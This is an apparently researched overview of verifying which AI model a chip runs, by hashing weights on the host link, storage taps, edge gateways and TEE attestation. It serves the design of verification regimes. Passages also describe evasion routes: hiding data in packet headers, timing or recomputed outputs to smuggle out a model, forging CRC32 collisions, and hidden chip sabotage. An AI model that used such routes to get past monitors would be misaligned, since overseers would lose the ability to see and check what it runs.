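# Verifying which AI model a chip runs by hashing the weights sent to it

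## How weights reach an accelerator and what a monitor on the link can record

A large AI model consists of a program and a very long list of numbers, called weights, whose values come from training. The program multiplies and adds tables of numbers in a set order. Many models share nearly the same program, so two models of the same design differ mostly in their weights. Companies run these models on accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as graphics processors (GPUs). An accelerator leaves the factory with no model in it, and a host computer has to send it the weights whenever an operator starts a model.

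An inspector could find out which model a chip runs by monitoring the connection that carries the weights to it. The monitor could compute a fingerprint of the weights as they pass, a short code that in practice only one sequence of bytes will produce, and the inspector could check it against the fingerprints of known or approved models. The idea is part of research on verifying agreements about AI. If two governments agreed, for example, to run only models that had passed certain safety tests, each would want evidence about the chips in the other's data centres, but neither would let the other's inspectors read its files.

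Researchers call the party that operates the chips the prover and the party that checks its claims the verifier. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya assumes that neither trusts the other. The prover wants to protect confidential data, and the verifier wants assurance that the prover is not evading the checks. Both take part in the procedure, but either may cheat if it expects not to be caught. In *Part II* of their report on guarantees built into AI hardware, Petrie and Aarne (2025) cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a known case of this behaviour, in which dozens of employees helped modify cars so they would wrongly pass their tests.

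A prover would much rather reveal a fingerprint of the weights than the weights themselves. The weights are an ordinary file, so anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model, and an inspector's promise to delete the file offers little assurance. The verifier can use a fingerprint of a few dozen bytes for comparison, but nobody can run the model with it.

### One load, step by step

NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, an introduction to programming its chips, divides a machine into a host and a device. The host is the main processor (CPU) and the memory attached to it, called host memory. The device is the accelerator and its own device memory. A program always starts on the host, which copies data to the device and launches the code that runs there. The host link, usually a PCIe connection, connects the two. On large AI accelerators, the device memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM),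 which sits in the same package as the accelerator's processor.

The simplest case is a model whose weights fit on a single accelerator. A model with 70 billion parameters, or individual weights, takes up 140 GB at 2 bytes each. AMD lists 192 GB of HBM for its MI300X, so the model fits on one chip with 52 GB left for working data. *BOOST* (2026), a paper on speeding up the memory traffic of language models, reports that DeepSeek R1 has 670 GB of weights. That model would need at least four MI300X chips.

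The model's 140 GB of weights start out as checkpoint files on a disk in the machine or on a file server elsewhere in the building. The host reads these files into its memory, and the time this takes varies widely. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports tests with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, whose weights occupy 16.38 GB. With the host's file cache emptied first, reads from a shared network file system ran at 34.7 MB per second, so loading all the weights would take nearly eight minutes. In a separate test of repeated starts, the software was ready in about 11 seconds whether the file was on the network or on local storage, because the operating system had kept a copy in host memory after the first read. A monitor on the cable from the storage server may therefore record nothing when the operator restarts a model, but the weights still have to cross the host link to get back into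 device memory.

Before the weights cross the link, the serving software builds the model's layers, in the right number and shape, but leaves them empty. In *Breaking the Ice*, Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang (2026) timed the startup of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, and found that this step takes about a tenth of a second regardless of the model's size. The software then copies the weights into device memory. The copying time grew in proportion to the amount of data, from between half a second and a second for models of 2 to 3 billion parameters to nearly five seconds for one of 16 billion.

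The link itself sets a lower limit. A PCIe 5.0 connection with 16 lanes, the kind on the MI300X, carries 64 GB per second in one direction, as Smith (2019), in *PCI-SIG Finalizes PCIe 5.0 Specification*, reported when the standard appeared. Data sheets often give double that. AMD's lists 128 GB per second for the same link, and Lockwood, in *PCIe Gen6*, explains the habit: the link can send and receive at once, so vendors add the two directions together. Loading uses only one of them. The minimum for the example is therefore

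140 GB ÷ 64 GB per second ≈ 2.2 seconds.

Newer hardware lowers it further, and some machines join host and accelerator by a faster link than PCIe.

Real loads are slower. The 16-billion-parameter model that Kabakibo and colleagues timed has about 32 GB of weights, so loading it in nearly five seconds means roughly 6.5 GB per second, a tenth of what the link could carry. At that rate, the 140 GB would take a little over 20 seconds. Even this is a small part of a normal startup. *InstantInfer* (2026) reports a total of around 160 seconds for models of about 70 billion parameters. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) attributes only 5 to 11 percent of a startup to loading weights, which would be 8 to 18 seconds out of 160. The longest stage is compiling the model's program for the chip. These measurements come from different machines, so the exact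 figures are only a rough guide, but they all suggest that the weights cross in one burst lasting seconds, during a startup that lasts minutes.

The host also uses this link to send the accelerator the code it runs, in small programs called kernels, and users' prompts, converted into numbers. The accelerator sends its answers back over the same link. A monitor in the right place could record all of this. Recording the code as well as the weights is useful because the same weights compute something different when a different program uses them.

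### After loading

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For every token the accelerator works through all the layers of the model, and to do that it has to read the weights again. Atmer, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Needs DRAM?*, use the same example of 70 billion parameters and 140 GB. To generate a single token the chip reads all 140 GB from device memory, while the rest of its memory traffic comes to less than 1.4 GB. (Models with a "mixture of experts" design read only some of their weights for each token, but these too come from device memory.)

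None of these reads uses the host link. Operators keep the weights in the accelerator's own memory because reading them from there is much faster. The MI300X can read its memory at up to 5.3 TB per second, so one pass over the weights takes at least 26 milliseconds. If the weights had to come from the host each time, every token would take 2.2 seconds. In practice, chips fall short of their peak memory speed, sometimes far short. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured NVIDIA's H100 running models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, one request at a time, at 27 percent of its rated 3,350 GB per second. That is still about 900 GB per second, roughly fourteen times the speed of a PCIe 5.0 link.

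Once the model is loaded, the link carries very little traffic. Cankaya allows 250 bytes for each token that a data centre sends to its users, most of which is packaging that the token does not need between the accelerator and the host. Even at 250 bytes per token, the model would have to write 560 million tokens to produce as much traffic as loading its weights did.

One exception is the kind of system that *BOOST* concerns, in which the accelerator reads host memory and HBM at the same time. If the operator keeps part of the weights in host memory, that part crosses the link repeatedly, and a monitor would have more data to work with. But a 140 GB model fits on a 192 GB chip, so the operator doesn't need this arrangement. A verification scheme should therefore plan for the ordinary case, in which the weights cross the link once and then stay where the monitor cannot observe them, possibly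 for weeks.

### Turning traffic into evidence

A monitor can keep a hash of the traffic instead of a copy, which would give the verifier the weights, something the prover wants to avoid. A hash function takes an input of any length and returns a short code of fixed length. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing*, an engineering firm's account of building such a monitor, lists the properties that matter. The same input always gives the same hash, two different inputs are very unlikely to share a hash, and someone who doesn't already have the input can learn practically nothing about it from the hash. With SHA-256, a common choice, the hash of the 140 GB of weights is only 32 bytes long, and changing one bit in one weight gives a completely different hash.

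The hash function has to be cryptographic, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash, even on purpose. Simple checksums protect only against accidental changes. Amodo Design illustrates the difference with a payment order and CRC32, a checksum meant for catching transmission errors. A forger can add a few chosen characters of padding to the end of two orders, one to send Alice 1000 and one to send her 9000, so that both have the same CRC32 value. A prover could do the same with weights, adjusting a few unimportant numbers until a forbidden model had the same checksum as a permitted one. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with a cryptographic hash.

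Hashes also let someone commit to data, which means publishing its hash now and showing the data later, if at all. For example, someone who has predicted an election result can publish the hash of a page containing the prediction and a long random number, then release the page after the vote. Anyone can hash the page to check that its author did not rewrite it in the meantime. (The random number stops people from discovering the prediction early by hashing likely guesses.) Cankaya's scheme for monitoring data centres works the same way. The monitor records the time and the hash, and the prover keeps the data. The verifier may later pick a hash and demand the data behind it, which the prover then feeds into a secured set of computers that both sides accept. The prover can hold the data without weakening the evidence, because altered data would no longer match the hash. Cankaya notes that even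 a nearly exact reconstruction of lost traffic is useless, since its hash will differ. Weights suit the method well in this respect because the prover already has them in a file.

A hash does not show who produced it, so the monitor also needs a digital signature. The monitor computes the signature from a message and a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Suppose the monitor signs the message "accelerator 7, 09:00, 140 GB, hash F". If the prover later changes 09:00 to 11:00, the check fails, and the prover cannot make a new valid signature without the secret key.

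In attestation, a device signs a statement about its own condition or about what it has handled. Many processors can already do this through a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected mode backed by keys in the hardware. Before sending patient records to a rented server, a hospital can use such a statement to check that the machine started with the software the provider promised. Petrie and Aarne describe systems that extend this to AI work. Keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software present at the start, and another key signs any data or code the operator loads afterwards. The message about accelerator 7, signed by a device that saw the transfer, is a load-time attestation. Its reliability depends on the secrecy of the device's key and on how much of the traffic the device sees, which is why Petrie and Aarne would put their monitor, the interlock, on the only path into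 the accelerator.

### From the load to the answer

Suppose that at 09:00 a trustworthy monitor records 140 GB going to accelerator 7 and signs the data's fingerprint, which matches that of an approved model. At 15:00 a user sends a prompt and gets an answer. Between those times, the monitor has recorded code, prompts and answers, but no further weights.

If a monitor fingerprints the weights as they cross the link at 09:00, and the verifier wants to know which model produced an answer at 15:00, the verifier has to assume two things: that the weights in device memory at 15:00 were still the ones that arrived at 09:00, and that the program that produced the answer used only those weights. The monitor observed neither, because it records traffic on the link and not what happens inside the chip. Can a record of that traffic still show which model produced the outputs?

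## Proposals to record weights on their way to the chip

Several groups have designed systems for recording the data that goes into AI hardware, but most would put the monitor somewhere other than the host link. Weights enter the data centre from outside or come out of a training run there, then travel from a storage system to a server before reaching the host link. Researchers have proposed monitors for nearly all of these earlier points. A monitor far from the chip is easier to install and covers many chips at once, but it gives the operator more ways to load unrecorded weights.

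### An interlock at the accelerator's entrance

The design closest to the host link goes back to *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a memo from August 2024. The memo proposes security hardware that would let the owner of an AI chip prove claims about its use. A small secure processor beside the main chip would check each computation against agreed rules, such as a limit on the size of training runs. An "accelerator interlock" would force instructions to pass through this processor before the main chip could load them. The memo's description of the interlock mentions only instructions, not weights. If anyone tampered with the device, it would permanently disable itself, perhaps by igniting nanothermite, a material that burns hot enough to destroy a chip. The goal was to have prototypes by the end of 2025.

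The British research agency ARIA then commissioned a three-part report on the idea. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) credit the original concept to their co-author David Dalrymple and call the small processor a guarantee processor. It would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, with access to all the information and instructions going in and out. It could sign a statement that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train, without revealing the exact amount. Owners or governments could also have it enforce rules, such as blocking the chip unless the owner had installed a firmware update in the last three months.

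The second part, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), describes the hardware. Its interlock is a component on the only path by which data and instructions can enter the accelerator, so weights would have to pass through it. A component that can read this data could also hash it and count the bytes, which is nearly everything a load-time attestation requires. Ideally, the interlock would read from a simple buffer on the path and leave other traffic handling to existing hardware.

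Petrie and Aarne want to treat the accelerator as a black box because its insides are complicated and secret. NVIDIA reportedly puts 10 to 40 small control processors on each GPU, and some of them run software with full access to the chip. A verifier who relied on measurements from inside would have to understand and trust all of this, and the manufacturer would have to share its designs. With a monitor where data enters the chip, engineers could adapt the verification system to a new chip more quickly and with less help from its maker. The disadvantage is that the verifier has to infer everything that happens after the data goes in.

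How well an interlock could identify weights depends on where it is placed. It could replace the server's network card, which connects the server to the other machines in the data centre. Petrie and Aarne consider this promising because outside firms could do it. Amazon already puts its own cards into NVIDIA's racks, and a modern card can process 100 GB per second. But large cloud companies would have to give up network hardware and protocols they have built for themselves. The card would also miss the weights when an operator restarts a model from the copy in host memory, because they cross PCIe without passing through the card. The card could work as an interlock only if the enclosure contained the whole server, including its disks, and the verifier had a record of everything that had ever entered the enclosure.

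A device plugged into a spare PCIe slot would also be easy to add. The trays of NVIDIA's NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs, have eight slots for drives, and operators may not use all of them. But a device in a spare slot is not on the path from host to accelerator, so it could not record weights as they load. It would have to read the accelerator's memory instead, which NVIDIA allows other companies' devices to do. Petrie and Aarne note that these reads pass through several other components, where a skilled operator might substitute false data, and that NVIDIA's confidential computing mode currently blocks such reads.

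The manufacturer could also build the interlock into the accelerator's own silicon or into a chiplet, a small separate piece of silicon beside the accelerator's. This version would be the hardest to bypass and take the longest to deploy. Petrie and Aarne guess that adding the change to all leading designs would take one to four years. Going by past generations, the older chips would then remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If the manufacturers had begun when the report appeared in April 2025, the process would end between the end of 2028 and early 2033. The engineering also gets harder closer to the processor, because an accelerator exchanges data with its own memory many times faster than over PCIe.

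Both sides would have to trust the guarantee processor and its enclosure. For the processor, Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing its design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips, or installing three processors from different manufacturers and accepting the majority result. They are less confident about the enclosure, since a state could probably break into the best current ones. That may be tolerable for verification, because an operator would have to open many enclosures without leaving a trace. The one existing prototype they mention measures electrical power, which can help distinguish types of work but does not identify the weights.

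### Taps on the storage network

A verifier who cannot change the accelerator can record the weights as they travel from the storage system to the server. Cankaya proposes tapping the network cables between the two, many of which are optical fibres. A passive splitter, made by fusing the glass cores of two fibres, would divert 5 or 10 percent of the light to a monitor and let the rest continue. The monitor would hash the traffic and record the time. Cankaya says the verifier could then tell which models the operator loads, which data sets it reads and when it saves checkpoints.

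The cost estimate is for a unit of 256 H100-class GPUs worth about $12 million. Its 128 storage ports could in theory carry 25.6 terabits per second, but storage traffic comes in bursts. Figures from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek show peaks of about 40 GB per second and an average of about 3. Cankaya therefore assumes that the ports are about 6 percent busy on average and provides for twice that, roughly 3 terabits per second. This takes three to six FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. Together with the optical receivers, the estimate is

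$15,000 to $30,000 for processing + $20,000 to $30,000 for optics = $35,000 to $60,000,

or 0.3 to 0.5 percent of the unit's price. That agrees with the range Cankaya gives for the storage network as a share of the whole data centre. An appendix to the same post puts the total at 0.6 to 0.75 percent. Its components add up to that only with a further $40,000 for new transceivers, the parts that convert between electrical signals and light, which an operator needs if the existing fibre is of a type that does not tolerate splitting. The lower figure therefore seems right for data centres with suitable fibre, and the higher one for the rest.

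The low price depends on many units sharing the same processing hardware, so the operator must not run all its storage links at full speed at once. Cankaya calls this a minor scheduling constraint that the taps could check. A more serious concern is that fast optical links have little signal to spare. Data from Meta's data centres suggest that losing half a decibel to a 10 percent split would measurably increase failures across a large fleet. A 5 percent split takes less light from the link but gives the monitor a weaker signal.

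Unlike the guarantee processor, the tap uses chips that only the verifier has to trust. The prover can check them because it puts a splitter on the tap's output cable, receives every bit that goes to the verifier, and recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the data. The German stock exchange already records its traffic with FPGA-based taps, and commercial devices of this kind cost less than $10,000.

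A storage tap, however, provides only indirect evidence of which model is on a chip. It can show that a server received a certain file at a certain time, but not whether the server passed the file on to any of its eight accelerators, or to which ones. It also records nothing when the server loads weights from its own memory or disks. Cankaya has not built a storage tap and lists a small pilot as future work.

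### Recording all traffic at the edge of the data centre

A monitor could sit even farther from the chip, where the data centre's cables leave the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, describes such a monitor, called the Secure Gateway Device. Its purpose is broader than identifying weights. An operator that runs secret work in a data centre eventually has to get the results out, and the device would make it hard to do so without leaving a record.

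Traffic passes through the device unencrypted. The device first rewrites the parts of each packet's header that a sender can choose freely, such as certain port numbers, because the operator could hide messages there. The replacement values must be random, and neither party can safely let the other choose them. So each side commits to a number, both then reveal their numbers, and the device combines them. It then releases the packets on a fixed schedule, because their timing could also carry a message. Finally, it hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier, over a fibre that the prover can monitor through a splitter.

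Recording at the edge is cheap because most of what leaves an AI data centre is text. Cankaya estimates that tap hardware for a site with 200,000 GPUs would cost $885,000, even with a hundred times the expected traffic. That is about 0.01 percent of the price of a comparable data centre. Storage costs more because the prover must keep everything it might later need to show. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 100,000 GPUs working at full speed would need at most 1,260 million GB a year, or about €22.5 million worth of hard drives. They put this at under 1 percent of the data centre's cost.

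A verifier could work out the text behind a short message's hash by hashing many likely phrases until one matches. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a verifier with one fast chip could recover any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They recommend sending at least ten tokens at a time, or hashing many packets together. Nobody could guess 140 GB of unknown weights this way. A verifier that already has the weight file can recognise its hash, but the scheme is meant to allow that.

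An edge device would record a weights file when it arrived over the network, possibly months before anyone used it. It would not record models that the operator trained inside the building, or which accelerator later received which file. Evidence about the running model would have to come from its answers, which the verifier could arrange to have recomputed in a separate facility. Recomputed answers do not always match exactly, which leaves room to hide data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. In the worst case, with 200,000 GPUs at full output, this comes to 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a 1 TB model in under three days.

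The device is still a concept. The Oxford team has simulated it in Python at about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. The researchers expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

### A complete system without jointly trusted chips

The edge device and the storage taps both reappear in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's 2026 working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Cankaya disagrees with the flexHEG approach, which requires a guarantee processor that two rival states could both trust, and advises researchers to put very little effort into such processors.

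The argument depends partly on how well a manufacturer can hide a flaw. Researchers have sabotaged chips by changing only the chemical impurities in the silicon, which adds no circuits and is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Petrie and Aarne's majority vote among three processors would help against a single bad supplier, but they think a state could open the enclosure that would hold all three.

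Cankaya proposes instead that each side check the other's chips from outside. By default, a tap covers the ordinary network connection of a group of accelerators. If the group only runs models, it can be as small as a few hundred chips. Monitoring training takes a larger group, possibly the whole cluster, or extra taps on the faster networks inside it. The tap hashes all the traffic on the connection, including users' requests, the answers and any files that the group loads, without identifying where one file ends and the next begins. The prover adds a manifest, a list of claims about what data each stretch of hashes represents. The verifier then picks some hashes at random, and the prover must bring the data behind them to an isolated auditing room inside the data centre.

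The room holds at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Optical splitters give all three the same data. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes and the manifest, reruns the work and determines whether the work followed the rules. A result can leave the room only if the clusters agree, and it normally contains little more than the hashes in question. If the sample includes a model load, the clusters can check whether the file is an approved model without the verifier ever receiving it.

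Whether the tap records weights being loaded depends on where the operator stores the files. If the storage system is outside the monitored group and the files arrive over the ordinary network, the tap hashes them. If they arrive over a separate storage network, the verifier also needs taps there. Cankaya treats these taps as optional because that network is faster and more expensive to monitor. The draft emphasizes prompts and answers more than weights because the violation Cankaya considers hardest to catch is running an approved model for a forbidden purpose, in which case the hash of the weights would be correct.

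Without jointly trusted chips, the parties would need to control who enters the building, inspect the cabling and install sensors for hidden radio signals. Much of the equipment also does not exist yet. For example, nobody has built the header-rewriting device as fixed circuits in an FPGA, and the cross-checking between the distrustful parties' processors still needs engineering tests.

### Software that measures the model before loading it

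Companies have made more progress with software that runs on the host and hashes the weights before they go to the accelerator. This approach relies on the security features of ordinary servers. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) made much the same point as the treaty researchers, that users of a service have no technical proof that it has loaded a particular model. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, worked with a startup on a demonstration that ran a model inside a TEE on an Intel processor. The owner could lease the model to another party without letting that party copy the weights. The demonstration was slow because it used CPUs instead of GPUs, and it still needed protection against some known attacks.

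That startup, Mithril Security, came closer to load-time attestation with BlindLlama, a service for running language models. It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found on most server motherboards. When the server starts, the TPM stores hashes of the server's firmware and main system files. The BlindLlama software then adds hashes of its own code, the model weights and the certificate that secures the connection to users. The TPM signs the list with a key that even Mithril's administrators cannot extract. A user who has the expected hashes can compare them with the signed ones. However, the TPM does not monitor the transfer to the GPU, so the user has to rely on the software to load the same weights that it hashed. This is why the list includes a hash of the software. Under Mithril's 2023 plans, the first public version would lack working attestation, and the next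 version would add it.

AICert, a related project described in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024), uses a TPM to tie a set of weights to the code and data that produced it. An entry in a reference list could then include evidence of how the developer trained the model, but this would not show that any chip had loaded those weights. AICert covered only fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on Microsoft's Azure cloud. No outside party had audited it, and Mithril Security's *Welcome to AICert!* warns against using it in production.

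EQTY Lab (2024) announced a commercial product, Verifiable Compute, which keeps a signed record of every piece of data and code used in training and running a model. It works with TEEs on Intel CPUs and NVIDIA's H100 and H200 GPUs, and the company said its first clients received it in December 2024. In a talk, *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, the company described a demonstration in which an outside auditor could confirm a medical imaging model's test results without rerunning the tests or seeing confidential details. The speaker put the computing overhead at 10 percent. EQTY Lab has since offered the product on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips. *Verifiable AI Inference*, a survey by dcolley (2026), lists a similar product, Tinfoil's Modelwrap, which links a commitment to the weights with the TEE's own measurements.

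These products are available sooner because they use security hardware that chip makers already sell, but their users have to trust those chip makers. According to Intel, Verifiable Compute is built on Intel's confidential computing technology and can use an Intel service to check the attestations. That may satisfy a hospital, but Cankaya doubts that rival governments would rely on commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, or even their own. Petrie and Aarne add that NVIDIA does not claim that its version withstands sophisticated physical tampering. A TEE also can't stop an operator from running other software outside it. Petrie and Aarne still think the approach may be good enough for regulation within one country, where a large effort to defeat it would be hard to hide.

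### A test bed, and what exists so far

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project to test such systems on working hardware. The company is fitting two servers, each with eight H100s, at a government-funded research institute that runs real workloads on them. The system is supposed to support claims about where the chips are, how the operator uses them and which model they have loaded. For claims about the model, it relies on attestation by the TEEs in the CPU and GPU. Lucid is also adding a programmable network card, but the card will commit only to statistics about the traffic, not to its contents, so it cannot fingerprint weights. Another component compares all these signals with the operator's signed description of each job.

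The testing may be the most useful part. The institute will attack the system according to a plan that Lucid cannot review beforehand, and they have agreed to publish even bad results. The planned attacks include forging attestations, falsifying power readings and physical tampering. The project is due to last 18 months and is meant to deliver prototypes of the network card and of a server-management module, among other things. Lucid says that the result will not be good enough for a treaty, and that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 accelerators.

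| Proposal | Where it sits | What it records | What the parties must trust | What it should show | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG memo (2024) | Between the chip and incoming instructions | Instructions | A secure processor and its tamper protection | Compliance with agreed rules | Concept |
| Interlock (2025) | On the only path into the accelerator | All incoming data and code, which it could hash | The guarantee processor and its enclosure | How the owner used the chip | Design; the prototype measures only power |
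| Storage-network taps (2026) | Between storage and servers | Hashes and times of file traffic | Their own chips, plus splitters that both can inspect | Which files a server received | Cost estimate |
| Secure Gateway Device (2026) | At the edge of the data centre | Hashes of all contents going in and out | Their own chips, plus guards on the building | That no results of secret work leave | Software simulation |
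| Low-trust system overview (2026) | On the network link of a group of accelerators | Hashes of requests, answers and file loads | Their own chips, plus physical inspection | What work the group did | Working draft |
| BlindLlama (2023) | On the host | Hashes of weights and software | The TPM and the server's software | Which model a service offers | First version lacked attestation |
| AICert (2024) | On the training machine | Hashes of code, data and finished weights | The TPM and AICert's software | Where weights came from | Proof of concept |
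| Verifiable Compute (2024) | In the TEEs of the CPU and GPU | Signed record of data and code | The chip makers and the product's software | What ran in training and use | Commercial product |
| Adversarial test bed (2026) | In the TEEs, network card and management module | Attested model, power and traffic statistics | Chip makers, with cross-checks from other components | Location, use and loaded model | 18-month project |

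Nobody appears to have built a device that identifies models from the data crossing the host link. The interlock would be in the right place to do this, but it has only been proposed. Amodo Design has worked on hashing network traffic, which travels between machines, and the commercial products measure the weights in software. The missing device would combine functions that engineers have already built separately, so its absence may be due more to how few people work on this than to how hard it is.

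## Computing a fingerprint and matching it to a known model

Weights arrive at an accelerator as a stream of small packets, mixed with code, prompts and control messages. The developer stores the same weights as files. To check whether the two match, a monitor has to turn the packets back into the bytes that the host sent, then hash those bytes in a way that someone else can repeat from the files. Existing hardware can do the hashing, but making sure that both sides hash the same bytes is harder, because serving software rearranges a model as it loads it, and moving one byte changes the hash completely.

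### From packets to a signed fingerprint

Nobody appears to have published a full procedure for the host link, but Cankaya's design for network taps and the tools that developers use to sign models supply most of the steps. If the link carries unencrypted data, the procedure could look like this:

1. The monitor copies every packet that goes from the host to the accelerator.
2. It discards the headers, which only help to deliver the packets, and keeps the contents.
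3. It puts the contents back in order.
4. It cuts the ordered bytes into chunks of a fixed size, such as 4 MiB (about 4.2 million bytes).
5. It hashes each chunk.
6. It hashes the chunk hashes together in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash remains, called the root.
7. It signs the root, along with the time, the number of bytes and the identity of the accelerator.
8. The verifier checks the signature and looks for the root in the reference list.

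Packet headers must be removed before hashing because they contain addresses, packet numbers and other details that change from one load to the next. Cankaya adds that operators don't normally store headers, and that storing them would roughly triple the storage needed. Packet boundaries are also a poor place to split the data, because on an ordinary network the operating system chooses them, and Cankaya notes that its choices vary between runs.

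On PCIe, the monitor has to restore the order of the weights. The accelerator usually fetches them itself by sending read requests for addresses in host memory, and replies to different requests can arrive out of order. Each reply carries a tag that identifies its request, so the monitor can sort the data by host address. To learn where in device memory the data went, the monitor would also have to interpret the copy commands.

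Steps 5 and 6 produce a Merkle tree. With four chunks it looks like this, where H is the hash function and + means placing two hashes end to end:

```
                  root = H(AB + CD)
                 /                 \
        AB = H(A + B)           CD = H(C + D)
         /         \             /         \
   A = H(chunk 1)   \      C = H(chunk 3)   \
              B = H(chunk 2)          D = H(chunk 4)
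```

Suppose the verifier wants to check that chunk 3 was part of a load, but the prover does not want to show the other chunks. The prover hands over chunk 3 and two hashes, D and AB. The verifier hashes chunk 3 to get C, combines C with D to get CD, combines AB with CD, and compares the result with the root that the monitor signed. If the prover has changed one bit of chunk 3, the comparison fails. The verifier can't reconstruct the other chunks from D and AB.

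A full list of chunk hashes could show which parts of a secret model come unchanged from a public one, because a verifier who already has a copy of a chunk will recognise its hash. A prover who wants to avoid this can release only the root hash.

For the 140 GB model, the numbers are small:

140,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 4,194,304 bytes per chunk ≈ 33,400 chunks

33,400 chunks × 32 bytes per hash ≈ 1.1 MB

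The tree has 16 levels of pairing, so checking one chunk takes at most 16 extra hashes, or 512 bytes. If two roots differ, the verifier can find a changed chunk in 16 steps by comparing the two hashes just below each root, following a pair that differs, and repeating this at each level.

The choice of chunk size is a compromise between storing more hashes and redoing more work to check each one. Cankaya and colleagues discuss it for the traffic leaving a data centre with 100,000 GPUs. Hashing every packet separately would produce up to 200 million GB of hashes a year. Making only one hash a month would take almost no storage, but checking it would mean recomputing a month of work. Weights are easier because the prover already has the file and can rebuild the whole tree from it, so the monitor needs to keep only the root. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning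 Models* (2025) describes how to build the tree while chunks are still arriving, so the monitor doesn't have to hold 140 GB in memory either.

An accelerator will load many models, and a prover might try to hide the record of one load. Cankaya suggests that taps could sign the roots of Merkle mountain ranges, which are rows of Merkle trees that a device can add hashes to without rebuilding the older trees. Each new signature covers everything recorded so far, so the verifier would notice a missing entry.

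### What the reference list contains

Developers already produce something close to a reference list when they sign models to protect users against tampering. Sigstore's *model_signing*, an open-source library, hashes each file of a model, or each section of a large file, and collects the hashes in a list called a manifest. The developer signs the manifest, and a user hashes the downloaded files and compares the two lists. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) describes a signature format of this kind in which one signature covers the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer (the part that turns text into tokens), so swapping any one file invalidates the signature on the whole set.

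Under an AI agreement, whichever body approves models would provide the signature, and it could list a model without publishing it. Cankaya imagines a treaty that would, among other things, require developers to commit to the hash of every checkpoint, including those saved during training, with at least one independent body, and to deploy only systems on an approved list. The approving body would need assurance that the model it tested had the committed hash, but it would not need to keep the weights.

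A monitor on the host link needs more than a signed hash of a model's file, because even an unmodified model does not cross the link as a copy of that file. The file begins with a description of its contents, which the host reads but does not need to send. How the host handles the rest depends on the software.

### Why one model produces many byte streams

A large model's weights come in hundreds of tables called tensors. One program may load them in the order of the file, another layer by layer, and a third may use several threads that finish in a different order every time. Programs also join tensors they use together. These differences change the root even though the numbers stay the same.

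Padding has a similar effect. Chips work faster with tables of certain sizes, so software often adds rows of zeros. For example, the early language model GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which programmers commonly round up to 50,304, a multiple of 64. With fixed chunks, the 47 extra rows shift everything after them, which changes the hash of every later chunk.

Transfer sizes vary too. For *Gleam*, a system that lets computers on a local network share GPUs, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recorded how seven AI programs copied their weights to the chip. In one image generator, the copies ranged from kilobytes to megabytes. Programs written with PyTorch, the most common framework, used fairly regular sizes. The sizes were more scattered in programs built on ggml, a library for running models on ordinary computers. A monitor that hashed each copy separately would therefore get different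 hashes from the two frameworks. Joining the copies before hashing would avoid this particular problem.

Splitting a model across several accelerators causes the most trouble. Consider a tensor of 16 numbers, which the file stores row by row, from 1 to 16:

```
 1   2 |  3   4
 5   6 |  7   8
 9  10 | 11  12
13  14 | 15  16
```

Suppose a file stores a 4×4 tensor row by row, with its weights numbered 1 to 16, and two chips share the tensor. If one chip gets the top half and the other the bottom half, each receives an unbroken stretch of the file. If the tensor is split into left and right halves, the first chip receives weights 1, 2, 5, 6, 9, 10, 13 and 14. Serving software uses both methods, often within one layer. In a real tensor with 8,192 weights per row, at 2 bytes each, a row takes up 16 KiB. When eight chips share the columns, each gets 2 KiB from every row. A 4 MiB chunk of the data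 sent to one chip therefore contains pieces of 2,048 rows and matches no chunk of the file.

Storage engineers have solved part of this problem to avoid storing the same data twice when two files are nearly identical. Hugging Face, which runs the largest public collection of models, uses a system called XET that lets the data determine where each chunk ends. As it reads a file, a program computes a simple hash of the most recent bytes and cuts wherever that hash has a certain pattern. Hugging Face's *Content-Defined Chunking Algorithm* aims for chunks of about 64 KiB and requires that the same data always give the same boundaries. If someone inserts a few bytes, the cuts soon fall in the same places as before, so the system can still recognise the unchanged chunks (*An introduction to XET, Hugging Face's storage system (part 1)*, 2026). A draft standard, IETF's *XET* (2025), pairs this method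 with BLAKE3, a fast cryptographic hash.

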